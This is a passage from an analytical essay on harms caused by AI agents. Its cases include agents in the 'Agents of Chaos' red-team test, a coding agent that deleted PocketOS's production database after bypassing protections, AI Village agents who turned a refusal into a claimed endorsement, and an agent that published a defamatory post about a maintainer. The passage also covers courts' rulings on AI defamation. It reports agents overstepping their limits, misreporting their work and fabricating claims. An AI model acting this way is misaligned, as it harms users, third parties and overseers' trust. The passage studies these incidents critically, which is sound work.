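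If the owner throws the vase out a week after the robot's lie, the loss appears in the state, but a measure whose baseline restarts at every step won't penalise the robot for it. By then the baseline already includes her false belief, so she would throw the vase out whatever the robot did that day. To penalise the lie when the robot tells it, the measure needs a model that predicts how the owner will act on it, and that model must include her belief as a variable.

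In the introduction to their 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues list recommendation systems that radicalise users and robots that break equipment as examples of harmful side effects. Their experiments, however, scored damage to patterns of green cells on a grid.

*Revisable by Design* notes that an operator can always roll back an AI agent's beliefs by cutting text from its context, the text that the model works from. There is no equivalent way to roll back what a human reader has come to believe.

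### Live agents with email and full control of a computer

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of live agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, a memory and chat channels. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run any shell command on its own virtual machine, and used email and the chat service Discord. Each had an owner, but other people could talk to it too, which OpenClaw's security guidance advises against.

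The researchers looked for single convincing examples of failure, and the cases they found range from destroyed files to a libellous message that spread among agents. They weren't trying to estimate how often agents fail, so these cases provide little evidence of how common such failures are in ordinary use.

In the best-known case, a researcher who didn't own the agent emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. The agent let slip that a secret existed, and she asked it to delete the email. It had no tool for deleting emails. After she kept pushing, it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and did so again when the agent asked her to confirm. It then wiped the email setup on its own machine and lost access to its mail.

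After the reset, the owner replied, "You broke my toy." He had to reinstall the software by hand, and the first installation had taken a long time. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The reset was an execution harm, and it did not delete the email. Anyone who believed the agent's report would have thought that the password was safe.

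Researchers in the same study tried to make agents waste resources. When one researcher asked an agent to watch its files until nothing changed, it watched for about three minutes and sensibly stopped. When she or a colleague asked for a version in which each check changed the file being watched, the agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!" When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill, but it left both programs running.

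In another attempt, a researcher told two agents to keep replying to each other. They did so for about an hour, then shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. Shapira and colleagues reported nine days or more in the first version of their paper, so that figure still circulates. An hour of chat between two agents probably costs very little. The background programs are more worrying because a short request left them running on the owner's machine indefinitely.

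Other people's capacity can also run out quickly. One researcher sent an agent more than ten emails, each with a roughly 10-megabyte attachment, and after the tenth the email server stopped working properly. She had also asked the agent to remember all their conversations, so it kept a file about her that grew with each one. The agent never told its owner that its storage use was growing.

### The PocketOS deletion

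PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent had deleted the company's entire production database. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), though an AI system wrote that summary.

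The hosting company, Railway, published its own account, which doesn't name the customer. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent was working on an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing it. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the work required. The agent used the token to send Railway a single delete command, which Railway's system carried out.

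A person who deletes a database on Railway's website has 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but the API the agent used had no such delay. The agent's command also made the backups of the customer, PocketOS, look unavailable. Railway still recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware confirms.

Another Railway customer seems not to have recovered their data after a deletion on April 13 through the same command. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's help forum, the customer asked for the data back, and an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The two cases may have differed technically, or Railway may have been willing to put more effort into the other case because it was widely publicized. If so, "permanent" partly meant that Railway didn't think recovery was worth the effort.

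In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work.

### Why the standard safeguards work

Backups lower C, the cost of repair, but they don't make a mistake less likely. They help only if the same mistake can't destroy them too. Railway keeps copies at a separate site for disasters. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that deletions through the programming interface, including those of customers' backups, would wait 48 hours, as they already did on the website. A delay works like a free, temporary backup. No one can react in nine seconds, but over two days someone will probably notice that the product has stopped working.

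Staged changes are edits that take effect only after someone reviews and releases them. Railway's users can look at a list of pending changes and discard any of them before they go live. While changes are pending, both D and C are close to zero because nothing has happened yet. However, an agent may find a way around the review. Abdelwahab admits that Railway had already built many protections of this sort, and the agent bypassed them by using an old interface directly.

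Rollback is harder for agents than for ordinary software. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as returning the agent to an earlier checkpoint and compensating for its effects on the outside world. Restoring the checkpoint without compensating for those effects can make matters worse. If an agent pays an invoice and then crashes, and the operator restores it to a point before the payment, the agent has no record of having paid, so it pays again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a demonstration of this kind of double payment. The remedy is a separate log of outside effects that survives the restore.

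Few systems offer rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of it in 27 of 435 works, and reversing outside effects such as payments was rarer still. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that looks up an undo action for each tool the agent used. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects. That is reasonable for a tool that only reads files, but it is wrong for a tool with irreversible effects, which has no undo action either.

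Spending limits suit resources because used resources can't be recovered. With a limit of 20 dollars a day, a loop left running over a three-day weekend costs at most 60 dollars, whatever caused it. The payment program or hosting company can enforce the limit without having to interpret what the agent is doing. Limits on running time, storage and the number of emails work the same way, and a time limit would have ended the two background programs in *Agents of Chaos*. None of these limits ensures that the agent uses the permitted amount well.

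Asking for confirmation lets a person decide before the agent does something irreversible. Suppose one deletion in a thousand is a mistake, and each mistake costs $50,000. A check that always catches the mistake saves an average of $50 per deletion, which is well worth a minute of someone's time. If a backup reduces the cost of a mistake to $100, the same check saves only 10 cents per deletion. This is one reason to ask only before irreversible steps. Another is that people who have to approve every trivial step may stop reading the requests.

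The person who confirms needs both the authority to decide and a correct idea of what will happen. The agent that reset its email asked twice, but it asked someone who didn't own the account. A request for confirmation is also a message, and it can be wrong. If an agent asks its owner to approve deleting a test database, but the database is really the live one, the owner may say yes.

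## Who is taken to be speaking, and with what authority

An owner who is asked to approve a deletion has to decide how far to trust the request, and her decision depends partly on who seems to have sent it. She can make two kinds of mistake. Misattributed authorship is being wrong about who is behind a statement, and false authority is trusting a statement more than it deserves. A fake email from a bank usually causes both, but each can occur without the other.

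### One sentence under three signatures

Suppose a customer asks an online pharmacy about two medicines, and the pharmacy's agent replies, "These are safe to take together." The agent gets such questions right 90 percent of the time, and no human checks its reply. The customer phones a pharmacist whenever she thinks an answer has more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong. Only the signature varies:

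| Signature | Who she thinks wrote it | How often she expects it to be right | Her error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | An AI system | 99 percent | False authority |
| Sam, trainee | A trainee called Sam | 90 percent | Misattributed authorship |
| Dr Lund, chief pharmacist | Dr Lund | 99 percent | Both |

When she sees the trainee's name, she is wrong about the author but has about the right amount of doubt, so she phones and finds out whether the answer is correct. With either of the other signatures, she takes the medicines without checking, despite a one-in-ten chance that the answer is wrong. Telling her that an AI wrote the reply wouldn't help in the case where she already knows.

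Attributing a statement to the wrong person can still do harm on its own. If a real trainee called Sam works at the pharmacy, people may blame him for an answer he never gave. Readers can also give a statement too little authority, for example by deleting a genuine safety recall notice because it looks like spam.

### What labels do to readers

Experiments also show that one error can occur without the other. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing.

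Of the participants who saw the human label, 89.3 percent believed it and so were wrong about the author. This made little difference to how much they trusted the message. On average, the messages raised support for the policy by almost 10 points out of 100. The human label added only about 1 point compared with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants' ratings of the message's accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two labels either.

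In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect, but only for bad arguments. They showed 505 people comments on news stories and asked them to rate the logic of each comment from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. These flawed comments scored about 3.4 when they were labelled as written by a human, with or without AI help. They scored between 2.4 and 2.6 when they were labelled as written by an AI, with or without human help, or had no label. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. Humans had actually written all of the comments with AI help.

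These results conflict less than they seem to. The messages in the first experiment were well argued, the researchers had corrected their factual errors, and both labels presented the author as an expert. If labels matter mainly when the content is poor, that experiment would have missed the effect. It also dates from July 2024, and people may think differently about AI now. In the second experiment, readers who saw no label were about as strict as readers who thought an AI was the author. So the human label seems to have made readers more lenient, and they may be similarly lenient toward an agent that signs with a human name.

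### What a statement does, and whose it is

In lectures published in 1962, the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three kinds of act that a speaker can perform with one sentence. The locutionary act is producing the words with their ordinary sense. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them. Saying "These are safe to take together" about two medicines, for example, could be stating a fact, giving advice or reassuring someone. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying the words, such as a customer's decision to take both medicines.

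Interpretive harm comes from a statement's effects, so it can occur even if the illocutionary act, such as advising, fails or never takes place. Perhaps a pharmacy's agent can't give advice because it lacks the understanding or responsibility that advising requires. The customer will still take the medicines if she thinks she has been advised to.

The sociologist Erving Goffman divided the role of speaker into three. The animator voices the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the person or organisation that the words commit. When a press officer reads out a promise that a speechwriter drafted for a minister, the press officer is the animator, the speechwriter is the author, and the minister is the principal. It is harmless to think that the press officer wrote the promise, but someone who wrongly thinks that the minister made one could lose money by relying on it.

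People can be wrong about who composed a statement (its author) or whom it commits (its principal), and the second mistake is often more serious. Air Canada's chatbot composed the false statement about bereavement fares and the airline's website displayed it, but Jake Moffatt needed to know whether it committed the airline. When an agent sends an email, the language model is the author and the mail program that transmits the words is the animator. The operator is the obvious candidate for principal, but may never have seen the words.

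### Whether an AI system can assert anything

To assert something is to state it as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates accounts that treat norms as essential to assertion from accounts that only describe it. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, gives the example of someone who tells you that the bank is open on Sundays. That person is responsible to you for the statement being true and for having a good reason to make it. If an AI system can assert things in this sense, it might have a similar responsibility to its readers.

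Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that current AI systems can't make assertions. They say that a system can do so only if its outputs have a descriptive function, meaning that they are supposed to describe the world correctly, and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text doesn't meet the first requirement. Further training for correctness may fix that, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that people still can't sanction the model.

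A sanction, as they understand it, requires listeners to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and the loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. A chatbot may satisfy the first two conditions, since people notice how reliable it is and their ratings shape its training. But on their view it has no interests, so nothing can be bad for it. They compare it to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. Nobody would say that pressing the button punishes the thermometer. The argument therefore depends on AI systems having no interests, and anyone who thinks that some of them do could accept both requirements and still reject the conclusion.

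Other philosophers reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that asserting something requires the ability to cooperate with a listener out of respect for what the listener wants to find out. We would owe such a speaker respect in return, and he thinks we don't owe language models that respect. He quotes the objection that if an airport announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, it should also be one when a computer plays the same words and passengers learn the same thing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that a model's words mean nothing because the model lacks the necessary intentions. Even if they are right, a customer who reads "safe to take together" will still act on what the words would mean if a person had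 written them.

Another option is to treat the chatbot as a proxy. In an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but the request is his. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that this works only when there is a clear principal. A police department that endorses every fine its AI system issues would qualify, but it is much harder to say who is speaking through a general-purpose chatbot. Another problem is that a proxy who reads out a script only passes on the principal's assertion, while one who chooses the words makes their own claims about what the principal thinks. Chatbots choose their words, so treating them as proxies still leaves open who is speaking.

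Williams and Bayne prefer a middle position, in which the ability to assert comes in degrees and chatbots have some of it, making them "proto-asserters". They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day. Her answer is more than noise, but not quite an assertion that she went to the zoo. Chatbots can defend a claim, explain it and take it back. Some research has found patterns inside models that track whether a statement is true, and changing those patterns made the models treat false statements as true.

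### Who answers for a false statement

If Butlin and Viebahn are right, a misled reader can't hold the agent accountable. A person or company that used the agent to speak for them may be accountable, but if nobody used it that way, nobody asserted anything. Someone could still be at fault for setting up the agent carelessly.

Williams and Bayne's comparison with children suggests that we might correct the agent and expect it to respond, but seek compensation from an adult or a company. They don't draw a conclusion about responsibility themselves.

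Löhr thinks that nobody is responsible for some of the statements a chatbot makes. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that keeps learning from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But he argues that Amazon isn't responsible if Alexa wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, because the device she bought needs time to learn and Amazon can't control each sentence it says. Alexa doesn't seem able to take responsibility either. Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our idea of responsibility to include some chatbots or accept that they don't really speak, and he prefers the first option.

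It isn't clear what a misled reader would gain from this, since a chatbot has no money to compensate her. The gap also looks narrower in law than in Löhr's example. The tribunal in Moffatt's case asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, which it could answer without deciding whether a chatbot can assert anything. Löhr could reply that his concern is what one speaker personally owes another, which compensation doesn't settle.

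His point about control is weaker for misattributed authorship. A company may be unable to predict what its agent will write, but it can decide the name and job title that go under it. If a pharmacy signs its agent's replies "Dr Lund", the pharmacy is responsible for that signature even if nobody could have foreseen what the replies would say.

### How a charity's refusal became an endorsement

AI Village is a public experiment by the non-profit Sage. It gives AI agents their own computers, internet access and a group chat, and sets them goals such as reducing global poverty. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in 2025 when four Claude models, made by Anthropic, tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained false claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

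One of the agents, Claude Opus 4.1, had built an online tool that checks whether people are eligible for benefits, and the agents wrote to charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied, and two of its representatives separately said no.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer International had "politely declined" the tool but that its answer showed it had "read and reviewed" it. Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this was "social proof". The agents' claims grew as they wrote more emails. Sonnet 4.5 told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, when another AI agent had done so. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. After dozens of emails, Opus 4.1 was describing the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

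A recipient could have known that an AI wrote these emails and still have been misled, because their false authority came from an endorsement that Heifer had never given. More generally, a reader who knows who wrote a message can still be wrong about who endorses a claim in it.

The agents also read Sonnet 4.5's account of the refusal and accepted it, even though Opus 4.1 had received its own refusal and at first interpreted it correctly. Opus 4.1's memory file contained both the refusal and the claim of social proof. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the agents' reasoning, and suggests they held contradictory beliefs without noticing.

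The same thing happened when the agents promoted a puzzle game, though this time it didn't start with a misread refusal. They invented player counts and testimonials from teachers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all accurate, but that is too few for a fair comparison. There is little evidence that the false claims persuaded anyone, since the only charity that replied had turned the tool down.

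### The thank-you email to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, the agents' goal was to "do random acts of kindness". Claude Opus 4.5 chose to email a thank-you to Rob Pike, a programmer who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text online. Willison (2025) reconstructed what happened from the project's public records in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The agent found Pike's address in the details of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and emailed him about six minutes later. It also emailed at least two other well-known programmers that day.

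Pike was furious and wrote on the social network Bluesky that "you people" were spending trillions on equipment and having "your vile machines thank me for striving for simpler software". In Austin's terms, the email was meant to work as thanks, but it caused anger.

Pike was right about who wrote the email. It came from an account named after Claude Opus 4.5, mentioned AI Village and linked to the project, and included a notice that the sender was an AI system. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* also describes the sender as a "user" with the model's name.

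Some readers took the name of the model for the name of the organisation responsible for the emails. Willison saw comments from people who were outraged that Anthropic would email strangers like this, although Anthropic had no part in running the experiment. The model's name was accurate, but Willison thought that crediting the emails to Claude was a bad design choice because it caused this confusion. Putting the operator's name in the sender field would probably have prevented much of it, but Pike would still have been just as unhappy about the email.

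No human at Sage decided to thank Pike. Sage set a general goal, and the agent chose him and wrote the message. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, responded by telling the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and said the team should probably have done so earlier. That amounts to accepting responsibility for sending the email. It doesn't mean that anyone at Sage felt the "deep gratitude" it expressed, and a thank-you note is worth little if nobody is grateful. Most of the email's claims about Pike's career were true, so fact-checking it would not have caught the problem.

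### Human posts on a forum for AI agents

Readers can also mistake human text for an AI's. Moltbook, a forum that only AI agents were supposed to post on, opened in January 2026. Within days, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion and declaring hostility to humanity, and screenshots spread around the world. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed on the site.

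This mistake about authorship also made the posts seem more authoritative than they were. A post that declares "I am conscious" is weak evidence of consciousness if an AI wrote it unprompted, and no evidence if a marketer wrote it. Li notes that a cryptocurrency rose 1,800 percent on the idea that the machines had become sentient, so some buyers may have lost money because of the mistake.

Li used the timing of posts to try to estimate how much humans influenced the accounts. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any time. He divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average length. Gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours give about 1.1. He counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

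Li classified 54.8 percent of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as human-influenced, 15.3 percent as autonomous, and the rest as in between. None of the six viral themes Li examined began with a clearly autonomous account.

He was able to check the measure after Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, because owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after it returned, 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. This suggests that the irregular accounts had more attentive owners, but an attentive owner hasn't necessarily written the posts. Signs of human involvement in the text, such as promotional language, were not significantly linked to timing. So the 54.8 percent is better evidence of human influence than of human authorship.

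The site's own checks can't establish whether an agent or a person wrote a post. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that accounts had to solve a puzzle before posting, but that a person could solve it by hand or with a language model and then post through the same interface as the agents. Even genuine agents follow files in which humans have specified the agents' beliefs and personality, so in Goffman's terms a post can have an AI as its author and a human as its principal.

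### Invented cases and a lawyer's signature

A court usually knows who is responsible for a filing, because a lawyer has signed it. Under US federal rules, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made reasonable inquiries and that the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Judges don't normally mind who drafted the text, since junior colleagues have long written drafts for senior lawyers to sign. The signature is supposed to show that someone qualified has checked the text.

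In *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them in 2023 and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Bryan Garner, who writes about legal language, argues that relying uncritically on invented authority suggests a lawyer has abdicated their judgment, which is worse than carelessness.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

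The numbers have fallen in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, though it was little more than half finished and some decisions may take time to reach the database. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think invented material is a major problem overall.

Charlotin counts decisions in which AI produced invented content, including a few where a court only suspected it. He doesn't try to count every fake citation, and the ones that fooled everyone are missing. In most of the cases he counts, someone caught the error, so the main harms were probably wasted time and penalties for the people who filed it.

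The errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or false statements of law. A simple search will expose an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument. Hicks also describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had since set aside.

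Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that a lawyer in a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, used an AI tool to revise a brief, and that the other side complained of invented quotations and invented legal claims. The lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The brief no longer attributed those exact words to a judge, but it still relied on the authority of decisions that didn't support it.

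Sometimes it matters a great deal who wrote the words. A victim personal statement tells an English court how a crime has affected someone, and much of its force comes from being that person's own account. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales Court Cases* (2026) summarises a Guardian report about a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews. The officer asked for the "most tear-jerking" statement possible, aiming to get the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but left the offender's four-year sentence in place. Even if the mother's experiences were real, the statement could have misled a judge about who wrote it.

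An invented case cited in a filing can also end up in a genuine court decision, when a judge names it to condemn it. A later search may then find it there. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the legal database Lexis has begun adding a notice to the top of such decisions, warning that they contain "references to unverifiable citations that may be invalid".

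## Damage to reputations and the limits of correction

The warning that Lexis adds to a court decision works because everyone who opens the decision sees it. Someone who has read a false accusation on a blog may never open that page again, and so never see a warning added later.

Reputational damage, a form of interpretive harm, is a change for the worse in what others believe about a person or organisation.

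### The same accusation from different sources

Suppose an AI agent falsely claims on a local forum that a caterer's food made a whole wedding party ill. The caterer has 40 regular customers who each spend 500 dollars a year, and all of them see the post. If it comes from an anonymous account, each customer might have a 2 percent chance of leaving, for an expected loss of 400 dollars a year. If the same post seems to come from the city's health department, the chance might be 30 percent and the expected loss 6,000 dollars. If the only readers live in another country, the caterer loses almost nothing, whoever seems to have written it.

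The damage to a person's reputation depends on how far each reader's opinion of them falls and on what that reader can do to them, so one hiring manager can matter more than ten thousand strangers.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer whom an agent called a prejudiced gatekeeper, volunteers on matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the maintainers were struggling with a surge of poor AI-generated code and had begun to require that a human who understood the code take part in every submission.

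In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change that would make part of the library slightly faster. Shambaugh had already found this improvement and had spent longer writing it up as an exercise for beginners than he would have spent making the change. He closed the agent's request as a matter of routine.

The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. The post accused him of rejecting the code because he felt threatened and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact. The agent later published an apology but left the original post online.

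The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a kind of social experiment. They had told it to fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it, "you should act more professional".

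The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to stand down when it was right, but it also contained the line "Don't be an asshole". It had no instruction to attack anyone.

Nobody has verified any of this. Shambaugh, writing on The Shamblog, estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without instructions or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. Part of his evidence is a record showing that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. That is good evidence that a program was operating the account, but the operator could have sent it a message at any point.

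The attack persuaded some people. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly in places that linked directly to its post rather than to his reply or the original discussion. This is a rough estimate by the person under attack, and people who leave comments aren't typical readers, but it makes sense that people who had read only one side tended to believe it.

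Shambaugh had advantages that most victims wouldn't. He already knew how such agents worked, and he could spend hours on the day of the attack drafting a reply. He thought his reply had worked "for now", and it may even have won him more admirers than before.

### Other systems that repeat a claim

Shambaugh had feared that an AI system would repeat the accusations to an employer. He reported no such case, but within days the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotes to his blog that he had never written, including a warning that false content "can become part of a persistent public record". His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, so he guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotes when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica admitted that they were AI fabrications.

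The invented quotes roughly matched Shambaugh's views, so they probably did little damage to his reputation. But when Ars Technica retracted the article and took it down, he worried that readers would take a vague statement about the site's standards to mean that the attack itself had never happened, and he said some did. He asked the site to restore the text and explain exactly what had been wrong with it. He also asked GitHub, where the agent had submitted its code, not to delete the agent's account, because he wanted a public record of what it had done.

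He asked several chatbots to research his case, and their safety filters often ended the conversation. Two commenters on his blog said that people had filled the agent's pages with a test phrase that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. If they are right, the refusals offer little reassurance about what a chatbot would report about an ordinary person who had been attacked in the same way.

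Agents can also spread accusations by email. In one case from the *Agents of Chaos* test by Shapira and colleagues, someone deceived an agent about who was instructing it, and the agent emailed a defamatory warning to its contacts. Shutting the agent down afterward would not have recalled the emails. The recipients may have trusted the warning more than one from a stranger because they had dealt with the agent before.

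Some readers of such a message may be agents. OpenClaw, the software in that test, gives each agent a long-term memory file, daily logs that it adds to, and a tool for searching them. If an agent records an accusation on Monday and the retraction on Thursday, a search on Friday could return only the accusation.

### Whose statement an AI output is

Victims who want a correction need to know whom to ask. Search engines have often avoided liability for false claims in their results because other people wrote the pages. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results, are harder to classify because a model writes new text based loosely on those pages.

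On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ruled that these summaries are Google's own words (case 26 O 869/26). The case concerned false claims about two Munich publishers. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes one claim, that a publisher was running subscription scams under shifting names. The court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims, with fines of up to 250,000 euros for each violation.

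PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports the court's reasoning that the overviews use their own wording, that they contain claims that appear in no source, and that treating them like ordinary search results would leave victims without a legal remedy. The publishers could have pursued the writer of a web page that accused them of running scams, but no page had, so they had nobody to pursue if the claim wasn't Google's.

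Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and called the overview "a self-contained statement", according to Connor, reporting for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not final.

A Georgia court had reached a different result a year earlier, in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court ruled for OpenAI before trial, partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact.

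Riehl was unusually well placed to doubt the claim that Walters had stolen from a foundation. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that chatbots make things up, and had seen OpenAI's warnings. He knew within 90 minutes that the claim was false. Someone who had never heard of Walters might have believed the same text, so the decision is a poor guide to cases involving other readers.

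The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over 22 outputs from 2025, including false claims that he had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record. Google doesn't argue that they are true. On July 24, 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the case, so it can move on to the exchange of evidence (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She took no position on whether an AI output can be defamatory, which Google had assumed for this stage only. She also left the effect of Google's disclaimers for later, because nobody had yet shown which users saw which warnings.

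Starbuck claims that Google's AI gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure he says came from the AI itself. Google objected that he was relying on the output of a system he called unreliable. Adams accepted the claim for now because a Delaware court must ask at this stage only whether an allegation is possible. The figure is very weak evidence of how many people actually read the outputs unless Google's own records support it.

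Delaware's rules also differ from the definition of reputational damage in that a plaintiff doesn't have to show that any reader believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory. Starbuck describes a woman who asked him whether assault allegations against him were real, and someone else who believed he had taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. If the woman accepted his answer, the lasting damage to her opinion of him may have been small, but the fact that the output reached her can still count legally.

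Because Starbuck is a public figure, he must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Complaints and retractions are therefore legally important. In Walters' case, there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output was probably false, but Starbuck says he warned Google's legal department twice before the 22 outputs appeared. A refusal to retract a false statement can also support a finding of malice.

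A retraction may not be enough when a system keeps writing new text. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises his complaint, which remains unproven. He says that in May 2025 an AI Overview falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence, and that Google apologised to him privately. In June 2026, he says, another overview repeated the claim, and in September one described him as a former drug "kingpin", which he denies. If Keene's account is right, Google would have to change whatever makes its system generate such claims, because removing one wouldn't prevent others.

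### How far corrections work

In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Participants generally remembered the correction, but many still used the paint and gas to explain details such as the thick smoke. They did so less when the messages gave another cause for the fire.

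This suggests that a bare denial, such as "The caterer did not make anyone ill," is weak because it doesn't explain why anyone said otherwise. Shambaugh's reply was better in this respect because it explained that an agent had written the post after he rejected its code.

Researchers have since combined many such experiments, with quite different results. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a small effect after correction, with a correlation of 0.05. Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants. They found that corrections had a large effect, between 1.14 and 1.33 standard deviations, but that misinformation still had an effect of between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations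 afterward.

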